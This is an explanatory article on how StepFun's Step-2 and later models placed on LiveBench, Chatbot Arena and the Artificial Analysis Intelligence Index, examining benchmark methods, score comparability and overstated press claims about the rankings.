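# StepFun's Step-2 and later models on international AI leaderboards

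## StepFun and how the leaderboards work

StepFun is a Shanghai company that trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2024, reports placed its largest model, Step-2, fifth on LiveBench, a public test based in the United States, and described it as the best Chinese model. Jiang Daxin, a Microsoft veteran, founded the company in April 2023, according to The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder* (2024). Few people in the industry noticed it for nearly a year. By then, according to KrASIA's *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?*, earlier start-ups had raised much of the available money, and StepFun's first funding round relied heavily on its co-founders' personal networks.

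Investors nonetheless came to count StepFun among China's "six AI tigers", alongside Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI. StepFun's models handle images and video as well as text (The Wire China, 2025). Jiang's strategy rests on "scaling laws", the observation that models improve, with diminishing returns, as developers add data, computation and parameters (the numerical values set during training). In a July 2024 talk, Jiang predicted models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, an ambitious forecast from a company with limited access to advanced chips.

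Step-2 was the first large product of this strategy. StepFun previewed it in March 2024 with two smaller models, according to the brokerage Guosen Securities (2024), and officially launched it that July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It has about a trillion parameters in a "mixture of experts" design. Only some of them process each token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one), so the model does less computation than one of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

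At the launch, StepFun claimed that Step-2 approached OpenAI's GPT-4 in mathematics, logic, programming and several other areas, and invited developers to apply for access, according to Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series*. StepFun kept the model's weights (its trained parameters) closed, so outsiders could check the claim only by sending questions to StepFun's own service. The version offered to developers, Step-2-16k, accepts up to about 16,000 tokens and is listed on LiveBench as step-2-16k-202411.

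### LiveBench

LiveBench is, in effect, an exam with an answer key and a changing set of questions. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) built it mainly to limit contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, inflating its score. Developers train models on large parts of the internet, and most benchmarks are online. *LiveBench* cites earlier research on Codeforces, a programming contest site, which found that models did far worse on problems published after their training data ended. On older problems, models did better the more often the problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

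In late 2024 the test had about 1,000 questions, divided into 18 tasks and six categories:

- Mathematics: recent school competition and olympiad problems, plus harder computer-generated exercises.
- Coding: writing programs for contest problems and completing half-finished ones.
- Reasoning: logic puzzles and questions about shapes in space.
- Language: word puzzles, correcting typos without touching anything else, and putting the shuffled sentences of a film synopsis back in order.
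- Instruction following: summarising or rewriting a news article under constraints such as a word limit.
- Data analysis: converting, joining and labelling tables.

The prompt typically includes instructions to work step by step, to guess if the model does not know the answer, and to put the final answer in a form that a program can find and check, such as between double asterisks. In one puzzle, the model gets clues about three people in a line and must give one person's hobby in a single word, so marking the answer requires no interpretation. For instruction-following tasks, the program checks only whether the text obeys the constraints, so a summary of the right length loses no points for being dull. White and colleagues acknowledge that the answer format itself requires some skill at following instructions.

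The leaderboard ranks models by global average, the mean of the six category scores, so each category counts equally, whatever its practical importance. OpenAI's o1-preview led the paper's late-2024 results with an average of 64.7. It scored 50.8 in coding, 64.0 in data analysis, 74.6 in instruction following, 68.7 in language, 62.9 in mathematics and 67.4 in reasoning. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second, six points behind overall, but a software company might well have preferred it because it beat o1-preview by 16 points in coding.

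White and colleagues object to using either language models or people as judges. Language models make mistakes when marking, and they tend to give higher marks to their own answers and to longer ones. Human judges respond to formatting and tone, and people who write their own questions may write poor ones or stick to a few favourite topics. Marking against an answer key avoids most of these problems but excludes any question without a definite answer, such as a request for advice.

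The maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test would be new after roughly six months. They also held back new questions for a month before publishing them. This limits contamination but doesn't eliminate it, because most of the questions are public at any given time.

The test has changed considerably since Step-2 was evaluated. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, counted seven categories and 21 datasets. Aigazine, a small trade outlet, reported that the maintainers overhauled the method around the end of 2025 to reduce gaming. Its list of results includes a separate score for "agentic coding", in which a model works through a programming job over many steps. According to the research group Epoch AI, each release has its own fixed tasks and marking rules,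 so scores are directly comparable only within a release. The 76.2 that Aigazine reported for Claude 4.5 Opus therefore can't be compared directly with the scores from November 2024.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answer key. LMSYS, a collaboration among several universities, launched it in May 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of the leaderboard. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025, and is now called Arena.

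A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers as bad. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the platform picks the pair and reveals the names only after the vote. Votes cast after the names appear do not count. The result measures what the site's users like. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. This mix puts a Chinese company whose customers mostly write in Chinese at a disadvantage.

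The site then converts the votes into a ranking. At first it used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it moved to the Bradley-Terry model, a related statistical method that finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. The new method assumes that a model's strength does not change, which suits a fixed version of a model better than a chess player, and it gave more stable ratings, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

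Only differences between ratings carry meaning; adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction. If one model's rating exceeds another's by d points, the probability that it wins a vote is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The constants 10 and 400 come from chess, and *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces the Arena code that uses them. For a lead of 50 points, d/400 is 0.125, 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75, and P is 1/1.75, or about 57%. If every vote picks a winner, the higher-rated model wins about 57 votes in 100. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win for each side, so when the data include ties, the 57% is a share of points. A lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, an advantage no user would notice.

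The ratings are estimates from a limited number of votes, so each has a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. Fewer votes make the interval wider. Chiang and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty by defining a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could therefore share a rank, as illustrated by a sample that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* published with its ranking code. The last column applies the 2024 rule to the top seven entries.

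| Entry | Developer | Rating | 95% interval | Shared rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | Google | 1124.1 | 1117.6–1130.5 | 1 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Google | 1097.9 | 1082.0–1113.8 | 2 |
| grok-4-0709 | xAI | 1093.3 | 1078.4–1108.3 | 2 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | OpenAI | 1079.4 | 1072.9–1085.9 | 2 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | OpenAI | 1078.1 | 1071.3–1084.9 | 2 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | Google | 1074.8 | 1064.6–1085.1 | 2 |
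| deepseek-r1-0528 | DeepSeek | 1074.5 | 1067.2–1081.8 | 3 |

Five models whose scores span 23 points share second place. DeepSeek's model is only 0.3 points behind the model above it but ranks third, because that model has a wider interval, which can improve a model's rank. Arena has since dropped shared ranks and now gives every model its own place, with a "rank spread" showing the best and worst places consistent with the intervals. Under the new rule, the same votes would put DeepSeek's model seventh, with a rank spread that begins at third.

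### The Intelligence Index

The testing firm Artificial Analysis instead combines other benchmarks, some its own, into a single score. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, in use since November 2026, has nine components in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the heaviest components, at 15% each, include AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated multi-week office projects, and AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. The machine learning writer Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, for an overall score of 26.0.

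Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions, mostly in English. Some components are marked automatically, as in LiveBench. Others rely on model judges, which LiveBench's designers rejected, though for AA-Briefcase it divides the judging among models from three companies to reduce favouritism.

Artificial Analysis rebuilds the index when models outgrow its components, and it has done so often:

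| Version | In use | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | January 2024 to February 2025 | First versions |
| 2.0–2.2 | February to September 2025 | Newer mathematics problems; tests of instruction following and long documents |
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | First tests of agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | Three older tests out; office work, factual reliability and physics in |
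| 4.1 | June to September 2026 | Harder agent tests, with more weight |
| 4.2–4.3 | September to October 2026 | AA-Briefcase and a test on long professional documents in |
| 5.0 | Since October 2026 | Four tests out; harder coding and science tests in |

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are not comparable. On May 31, 2026, under version 4.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61, GPT-5.5 scored 60 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 54, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the ranking. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.1, with the same three models at 56, 55 and 43. The two American models lost five points each and Kimi lost eleven, so Claude's lead over Kimi grew from 7 points to 13. Because the models lost different amounts, no fixed correction can convert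 one version's scores into another's. StepFun's Step 5 Preview scored 44 under version 4.3, which is comparable only with other models' scores under that version.

### What a rank leaves out

A model's rank does not show how far it is from the models above and below it. In the LiveBench results of late 2024, the first model led the second by 6.2 points, and the second led the third by 0.3. Chatbot Arena's confidence intervals show which gaps are too small to trust, but press reports that quote only the rank usually omit them.

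Leaderboard rankings also leave out models that nobody entered. LiveBench's maintainers pay for much of the testing, and they keep only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models on the board. A title such as "best Chinese model" therefore means the best of the Chinese models they chose to run, in the versions they could access.

Developers with many entries also push other developers' models down the table. LiveBench aimed to keep about two versions of each model family, but the top fifteen in the paper's results include four versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together account for twelve of the fifteen. The Intelligence Index lists the same model several times at different settings for how long it reasons. On May 31, 2026, GPT-5.5 held second, third and sixth place. In the Arena sample above, DeepSeek's model is in the seventh row, but DeepSeek ranks fourth among developers,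 which is the more useful number for comparing companies or countries. Readers have to work out that ranking themselves.

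## Step-2 on LiveBench and Chatbot Arena in late 2024

In the LiveBench results published by White and colleagues, Step-2 ranks seventh of 40 models, with a global average of 55.1. Reports in November 2024 had placed it fifth. The table below compares its scores with those of the models ranked closest to it and the best model from Alibaba's Qwen family. No DeepSeek model is listed.

| Place | Model | Average | Coding | Data analysis | Instruction following | Language | Mathematics | Reasoning |
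|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 56.7 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 65.4 | 40.9 | 59.2 | 72.3 |
| 5 | gemini-exp-1114 (Google) | 56.0 | 52.4 | 57.5 | 77.1 | 38.7 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| 6 | gemini-exp-1121 (Google) | 56.0 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 80.1 | 40.0 | 62.8 | 45.8 |
| 7 | step-2-16k-202411 (StepFun) | 55.1 | 46.9 | 54.9 | 79.9 | 44.5 | 48.9 | 55.5 |
| 8 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 (OpenAI) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 68.6 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 53.9 |
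| 9 | gemini-1.5-pro-002 (Google) | 53.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 70.8 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 47.9 |
| 20 | qwen2.5-coder-32b-instruct (Alibaba) | 45.0 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 58.7 | 23.2 | 45.9 | 42.1 |

Among the 40 models, Step-2 came second in instruction following, fifth in data analysis, seventh in reasoning, tenth in both language and mathematics, and sixteenth in coding.

StepFun claimed in July 2024 that Step-2 approached GPT-4. The LiveBench results support that claim, at least for the version tested in November, which StepFun may have improved since the launch. Step-2 had a higher average score than all seven versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the table, though four of them beat it in coding.

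### From fifth place to seventh

*Chinese AGI Startup ‘StepFun’ Developed ‘Step-2’* (2024), a marketing blog post from 20 November, reported that Step-2 ranked fifth and gave four of its six category scores. Two of those four scores differ from the published results.

| Category | Blog post, 20 November | Published results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 86.57 | 79.9 | −6.7 |
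| Reasoning | 58.67 | 55.5 | −3.2 |
| Mathematics | 48.88 | 48.9 | none |
| Coding | 46.87 | 46.9 | none |

The mathematics and coding scores match, which suggests that the blog's figures came from LiveBench and that its maintainers later changed questions in the other two categories. The instruction-following questions by White and colleagues on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, include a set dated 25 November 2024. In one question from that set, the model must paraphrase the opening of a Guardian sudoku page, using certain keywords and putting the whole paraphrase in quotation marks.

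If the published scores come from this newer set, Step-2's score fell by almost seven points when the questions changed. The new questions may have been harder for every model, or Step-2 may have seen the old ones in training. We would need the other models' scores on the old set to tell which. Contamination can't explain the whole result, though, because Step-2's 79.9 was still within 0.2 points of the best score in the category.

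Step-2 fell from fifth to seventh partly because Google's gemini-exp-1121 joined the board. That model's name dates it to 21 November, after the fifth-place ranking, which was reportedly from 19 November. Without it, Step-2 is sixth.

The older scores can account for the other place. Combining the blog's four scores with the published ones for data analysis and language gives Step-2 an average of 56.7. That is above gemini-exp-1114 and level with o1-mini for fourth place, clearly behind o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation mixes Step-2's old scores with newer ones for the other models, so it shows only that fifth place was plausible. LiveBench may also not have added gemini-exp-1114 yet, as it was five days old.

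### How much instruction following mattered

The blog's four scores average 60.2. This figure is not comparable to the global average of 58.5 that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in second place, because LiveBench's global average also includes data analysis and language, and language was Step-2's weakest category.

Without instruction following, the other three scores average 51.5. That drop makes Step-2 look like a model that owed its rank to one skill. But nearly every model in the upper part of the table does better at following instructions than at anything else, so a fair test removes the category for all of them. The average of the other five categories is

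(6 × global average − instruction following) / 5

For Step-2 this is (330.6 − 79.9) / 5, or 50.1.

| Model | Average, six categories | Place | Average, five categories | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 56.7 | 4 | 54.9 | 4 |
| gemini-exp-1114 | 56.0 | 5 | 51.8 | 5 |
| gemini-exp-1121 | 56.0 | 6 | 51.2 | 6 |
| step-2-16k-202411 | 55.1 | 7 | 50.1 | 8 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 53.8 | 8 | 50.8 | 7 |
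| gemini-1.5-pro-002 | 53.4 | 9 | 49.9 | 9 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 52.6 | 10 | 49.5 | 10 |

When instruction following is excluded from the average, Step-2 falls only one place, behind the August version of GPT-4o. Step-2 had led that model by 1.3 points overall, but its 11.3-point advantage in instruction following had added 1.9 points to its average.

The distances change more than the ranks do. O1-preview's lead over Step-2 grows from 9.6 points to 12.6, and o1-mini's from 1.6 to 4.8.

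The instruction-following category also deserves less weight as a sign of general ability. White and colleagues found that its scores correlate relatively weakly with those in all the other categories, while scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning tend to rise and fall together. When they plotted each model's instruction-following score against its global average and fitted a straight line, Step-2 was one of the outliers they labelled. The category covers 16 kinds of instruction, such as writing a set number of paragraphs or ending with a fixed phrase. Following them is useful to a business that feeds a model's answers into other software, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve a hard problem.

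### Fifth in the world

Step-2 was probably the fifth-ranked model on 19 November and was seventh in the published results. StepFun ranked fourth among developers, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ahead of Meta (51.1), Abacus.AI (50.1), Mistral (47.0) and Alibaba (45.0). Google ranked above StepFun only because of two experimental models. Its best regular Gemini 1.5 Pro model scored 53.4, less than Step-2.

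Fourth place among developers is a more impressive result for a 19-month-old company than the one in the headlines. Ranking by developer also avoids the double counting that lowered Step-2's place in the list of models, where two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two experimental Gemini models ranked above it.

These rankings are approximate. If each of the roughly 1,000 questions were marked right or wrong, chance in the choice of questions would move a score near 55 by about three points either way, and every model from fourth place to eleventh was within three points of Step-2. The true uncertainty is somewhat different because LiveBench gives partial credit on some tasks and weights its categories equally. Comparisons between models are also more reliable than single scores, since all the models answer the same questions. Still, there is better evidence that Step-2 belonged in the group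 behind the leaders than that it held any particular rank.

### The best Chinese model

Only three of the 40 models in the table came from Chinese developers: Step-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5. Step-2 scored ten points higher than the better Qwen model, but this is a weak test because one Qwen model has only 7 billion parameters and the other, with 32 billion, is specialised in coding. The coding model outscored Step-2 on coding, 56.8 to 46.9, with about 3% as many parameters.

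The table omits the stronger rivals, but the paper's text gives some idea of how they did. White and colleagues say they tested DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger general-purpose model, and describe the larger Qwen as virtually tied with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the lead among open-weight models. Llama scored 51.1, so Step-2 probably led the larger Qwen by about four points. DeepSeek-V2.5 also had open weights but was not one of the two leaders, so it presumably scored lower still.

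Step-2 was therefore arguably the best Chinese model that LiveBench had tested. This does not show that it was the best in China, because the published table includes no models from the other five "tigers".

The claim that Step-2 was the first Chinese model to enter the top ten is much weaker. It was the only Chinese model in the published top ten, and even in the top nineteen, but another may have entered the top ten earlier. The paper's text ranks the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet second and o1-mini third, which fits the leaderboard before Anthropic released the October version of Sonnet.

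At that point, going by the published scores, only seven models stood above Llama 3.1 405B:

- o1-preview and o1-mini
- the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- two versions of GPT-4o
- two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro

Llama would have been eighth, and a Qwen model virtually tied with it would have been eighth or ninth. This ranking is a reconstruction, and models that the maintainers later removed could have pushed Qwen lower. Still, Alibaba quite likely reached the top ten some weeks before StepFun. It is safer to say that Step-2 ranked higher than any earlier Chinese model.

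Step-2's lead among Chinese models was probably brief. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3*, 37 days after the reported LiveBench ranking. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 scores 132, one point below the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That Claude model led Step-2 by 3.4 points on LiveBench.

A coding test gave similar evidence. The software developer Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, reported that a preview of the model had scored 48.4% on the Aider Polyglot leaderboard, behind only OpenAI's o1 and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Coding was Step-2's worst category by rank. But Aider Polyglot and LiveBench are different tests, and without a LiveBench score for DeepSeek-V3, it is uncertain when Step-2 lost its lead there. If DeepSeek-V3 did overtake it on LiveBench, Step-2 had been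 the top Chinese model there for little more than five weeks.

### How the result was read

The blog post of 20 November presented the ranking as proof that Chinese start-ups could build high-quality AI. It praised Step-2's instruction following and reasoning and said its coding and mathematics needed improvement. This is a reasonable reading of those four scores, but the post omitted Step-2's weak language score.

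A month later, Zhang (2024) wrote in *Chinese AI Unicorn Stepfun Secures $100 Million in New Funding Round*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, that Step-2 had "topped" LiveBench on 19 November. This is incorrect, since o1-preview was almost ten points ahead in the published results. In the same sentence, Zhang describes Step-2 as the first Chinese-language model to enter the top ten, which would be an odd detail to add if it had ranked first.

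"Topped" may be a loose translation of a Chinese phrase for getting onto a ranking, or the writer may have meant that Step-2 ranked first among the Chinese entries. The article is also inconsistent about the funding, which is $100 million in the headline and several hundred million in the text. "Chinese-language" is misleading too, because LiveBench had no tasks in Chinese. White and colleagues said they hoped to add tasks in languages other than English. Step-2 was ranked on English tasks, which makes the result more creditable for a Shanghai company but doesn't show how well the model handled Chinese.

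The context probably encouraged the stronger version of the claim. Zhang's article was about a funding round whose backers included a Shanghai state investment company, Tencent and Qiming Venture Partners, and the LiveBench result appeared in it as evidence of the company's progress. A foreign leaderboard ranking is convenient for this purpose because it comes from neither the company nor its investors.

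Other accounts described StepFun differently. In its coverage of the same round, SiliconANGLE (2024) pointed to Step-1V, a smaller model that handles images as well as text. On its Hugging Face profile, StepFun described Step-2 as a "cutting-edge" mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. TechNode, in a survey of the six tigers written around the end of 2024, credited the company with strong image, video and speech technology and did not mention LiveBench.

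TechNode reported that two models from 01.AI, Yi-Lightning and Yi-Large, had been the top Chinese models on the LMSYS leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. StepFun and 01.AI could both claim to have the highest-ranking Chinese model because they were citing different tests. LiveBench scores responses against an answer key, while Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes.

### Chatbot Arena

No Chatbot Arena entry date, rating, confidence interval or vote count has been found for Step-2, and neither the blog post nor Zhang's article mentions the Arena. Step-2 may still have appeared there, but there is no basis for ranking it, including relative to 01.AI's models.

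Step-2's LiveBench score cannot establish its Chatbot Arena rank either. White and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the two leaderboards, but their 20 models ranged from GPT-4o down to Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. Almost any two sensible tests would place GPT-4o above Phi-3-mini, so a high correlation over that range is much weaker evidence that the leaderboards agree on the order of models a point or two apart, which ranking Step-2 would require. The comparison also included no Chinese models.

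White and colleagues found that some models did noticeably better on one board than on the other. Google's Gemini 1.5 models were stronger on Chatbot Arena than their LiveBench scores suggested, and the researchers guessed that people liked the style of their answers. Predicting Step-2's Arena performance from its LiveBench scores would be especially risky, because its best LiveBench category ignores how well an answer reads, while Arena voters can base their choice almost entirely on that.

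## StepFun's later models on leaderboards, 2025 and 2026

Almost a year after LiveBench tested Step-2 in English, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested it and a newer StepFun model in Chinese. Their paper, *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, compares 37 models on olympiad problems. Five of the six researchers work at the University of Hong Kong's business school and the sixth at Xi'an Jiaotong University. They marked the answers for correctness, logical coherence and originality of method, then combined the marks into a weighted score. Judging by the published numbers, correctness counts most. The table shows selected results.

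| Place | Model | Correctness | Coherence | Originality | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5, thinking mode (OpenAI) | 48 | 47 | 44 | 48 |
| 5 | o4-mini (OpenAI) | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| 7 | Qwen 3, thinking mode (Alibaba) | 29 | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| 7 | Step R1-V-Mini (StepFun) | 26 | 33 | 22 | 28 |
| 17 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 17 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| 27 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 | 8 | 19 | 12 |
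| 35 | Step-2 (StepFun) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Step R1-V-Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. All six models above it were American, so it tied with Qwen 3 for first place among Chinese models. StepFun also tied for fourth place among developers, behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It had also ranked fourth on LiveBench with Step-2.

The exact order could easily have been different. Step R1-V-Mini led the next two models by one point, and the coherence and originality marks move in steps of just under three points, which suggests that the test had few questions.

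Step-2 tied for last place with two other Chinese models. A version of GPT-4o that Step-2 had narrowly beaten on LiveBench scored five points higher than Step-2 here. Most of the models near the bottom answer without long reasoning, which can raise a model's score considerably. Claude 4 Opus, for example, scored 33 in thinking mode and 21 without it. By October 2025, Step-2 was old, and models like it that answer without long reasoning had fallen behind on hard problems.

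In the university's separate test of multimodal reasoning, which uses images as well as text, Step R1-V-Mini reportedly came joint eleventh with 80 points, against 91 for the leader.

### Scores on the Intelligence Index

In 2026, StepFun promoted its main models by citing their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Neither its announcement of Step 5 Preview nor the press reports on Step 5 cite a Chatbot Arena rating for text or images. The scores are listed below with the index version used for each.

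| Model | Released | Score | Index version | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 17 | 4.3 | September 2026 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 28 May 2026 | 19 | 4.3 | September 2026 |
| Step 5 Preview | 20 September 2026 | 44 | 4.3 | September 2026 |
| Step 5 Preview | (same model) | 29 | 5.0.1 | November 2026 |
| Step 5 | 1 December 2026 | 40 | 5.0.1 | December 2026 |

The scores for the two Flash models come from Artificial Analysis' *StepFun*, a page that compares the company's models. Both models are much smaller than Step-2, with just under 200 billion parameters each. Step 5 Preview has 600 billion and uses 27 billion of them for each token. Its 25-point lead over Step 3.7 Flash is a real improvement, since both scores come from the same version of the index.

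StepFun's Step 5 scored 40 in December, 11 points above its preview. EconoTimes' *StepFun Says Step 5 Scores 40, Uses 53% Fewer Output Tokens* (2026) compares that score with the Preview's 29, the score Artificial Analysis gave it when rescoring it under version 5.0.1. The Preview's 44 from September predates the rescoring, so it isn't directly comparable with Step 5's 40.

The December score almost certainly comes from version 5.0.1 too. The one discrepancy is that the launch reports list a Step 5 score of 44.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a coding test, while version 5.0.1 uses Terminal-Bench 4.0. StepFun may have run the newer test itself.

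### Why the Preview lost 15 points

Comparing the weights that Artificial Analysis published for versions 4.3 and 5.0 shows how much of the exam changed.

| Share of the index | In version 4.3 | In version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and half the weight of GDP.pdf | The same tests |
| 35% | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and AA-Omniscience | Revised versions of the same tests |
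| 30% | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and the other half of GDP.pdf | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science |

The first of the two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 coding tasks from real software projects and measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. A model gets zero on a task if it fails any essential check. The second, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 research tasks, and a model passes one only if its work passes every check. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best model with downloadable weights scored 28% on FrontierCode and 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

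If the Preview did no better than that, the new tests gave it at most

0.15 × 28 + 0.15 × 13 = 6.2 points

out of a possible 30. Suppose it had averaged 50% on the material they replaced, which would have been worth 15 points. The swap alone would then have cost it almost nine of the 15 points it lost. The 50% is only an example, but it shows that a fall of this size needs no decline in the model.

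Some of the revised tests became harder too. CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, lost the 30 questions that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. Earlier revisions had similar effects. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced version 3.0.

So the new version explains the fall, but it did more than rescale the scores, because open-weight models generally lost more than the leaders. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on the new scale with 58, twice the Preview's score.

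In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, Yang (杨, 2026) stressed another change: 60% of the index now uses private questions or hidden answers, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. Some models' older scores could therefore have been inflated. But Artificial Analysis found the widest gap between open models and the leaders on Terminal-Bench-Science and the revised Humanity's Last Exam, neither of which is private, so harder tasks probably mattered more than secrecy. There is no evidence of contamination for the Preview itself.

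Most of Step 5's 11-point gain came from areas other than office work. Its AA-Briefcase rating rose from 1,421 to 1,479. The index converts the rating to a score with the formula (rating − 500) / 2000 and weights it at 15%, so this added only 0.4 points. Its score on AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine work across business apps, rose from 51% to 65.5% and added about 0.7 points.

That leaves almost ten points for coding, science, general knowledge and long documents. A good part of them probably came from FrontierCode, where Step 5 more than doubled the Preview's score, according to *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr).

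### An open model without open weights

StepFun's *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026), the launch announcement of 20 September, placed the model among the world's top three open models. StepFun promised the weights for 15 October in the same announcement, so for the first 25 days nobody outside the company could download the model it was calling open.

A day later, 爱范儿's *24 小时内，阶跃新旗舰 Step 5 Preview 晋升至 AA 全球开源前二！* (2026) said that the Preview had risen from third to second among open models, passing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It also mentioned a new version of the index, 4.3.2, and said Artificial Analysis had tested the models more than ten times to confirm the results.

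According to the index's version history, version 4.3.2 changed how Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings for AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, which together made up a quarter of the index. The Preview's published score remained 44, so it probably gained its place because of this change, which is possible only when models' scores are very close.

Artificial Analysis' *Step 5 Preview*, the firm's page for the model, meanwhile labelled it proprietary and ranked it 25th of 200. This sounds much worse than second, but it answers a different question. The firm compares a proprietary model with all models in the same price band, open or closed. It counts three parts input to one part output, so the Preview's price was

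(3 × $1.00 + $2.70) / 4 = $1.43 per million tokens

which put it in the most expensive of three bands, with the leading American models. The median score in that class was 25. Nor was 25th the model's place in the world, because the class leaves out every cheaper proprietary model.

The claim was premature, but StepFun did release the weights as promised. 智东西's *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026) reported on 15 October that the company had put two versions of the weights on Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. Artificial Analysis later changed the label to "open".

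Like StepFun, Artificial Analysis described a model as open before its weights were released. In its October announcement, it called Kimi K3.1 Pro the top open-weights model, with a score of 46, while noting that Moonshot had yet to release the weights. It had earlier made StepFun wait for the same label.

The Preview lost its high place twelve days after its weights came out, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both scored 32, the highest of the models that people could already download. The Preview scored 29, which made it third at best, even without counting Kimi K3.1 Pro.

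智东西 based its article's headline on another ranking, weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. By 15 October the Preview was second, with about 18.8 trillion tokens in seven days. This is good evidence that developers were using it, but counting tokens favours models that write a lot. In the September tests, the Preview produced 160 million tokens, compared with 90 million for the median model in its class.

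### First in the world below a trillion parameters

The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) made a bolder claim for Step 5 in the headline of *阶跃Step 5正式发布！万亿参数以下综合智能全球第一* (2026), which ranks the model first in the world in overall intelligence below a trillion parameters. The text of the article limits the comparison to tested models whose *known* size is below a trillion.

Most of the strongest competing models fall outside this category. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models, and StepFun's own comparison charts list those sizes as "unknown". Large Chinese models such as Kimi K3 are also excluded, because their published sizes are above the limit. By late October, at least seven models had scored above 40 on version 5 of the index: five from OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Step 5 could therefore rank no higher than eighth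 overall.

Step 5 still did respectably within its category, scoring eight points more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 had in October. It also passed Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which had scored 36.

Size matters most to people who run a model on their own machines, since they need enough memory for all its parameters. They could not yet run Step 5 this way. Faisal (2026), in *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model That Cuts AI Task Costs*, an article for the technology site Paktechstan, reported that the finished model was available only through online services. StepFun had promised open weights without giving a date. For anyone paying by the token, the relevant comparison is price and quality, not size.

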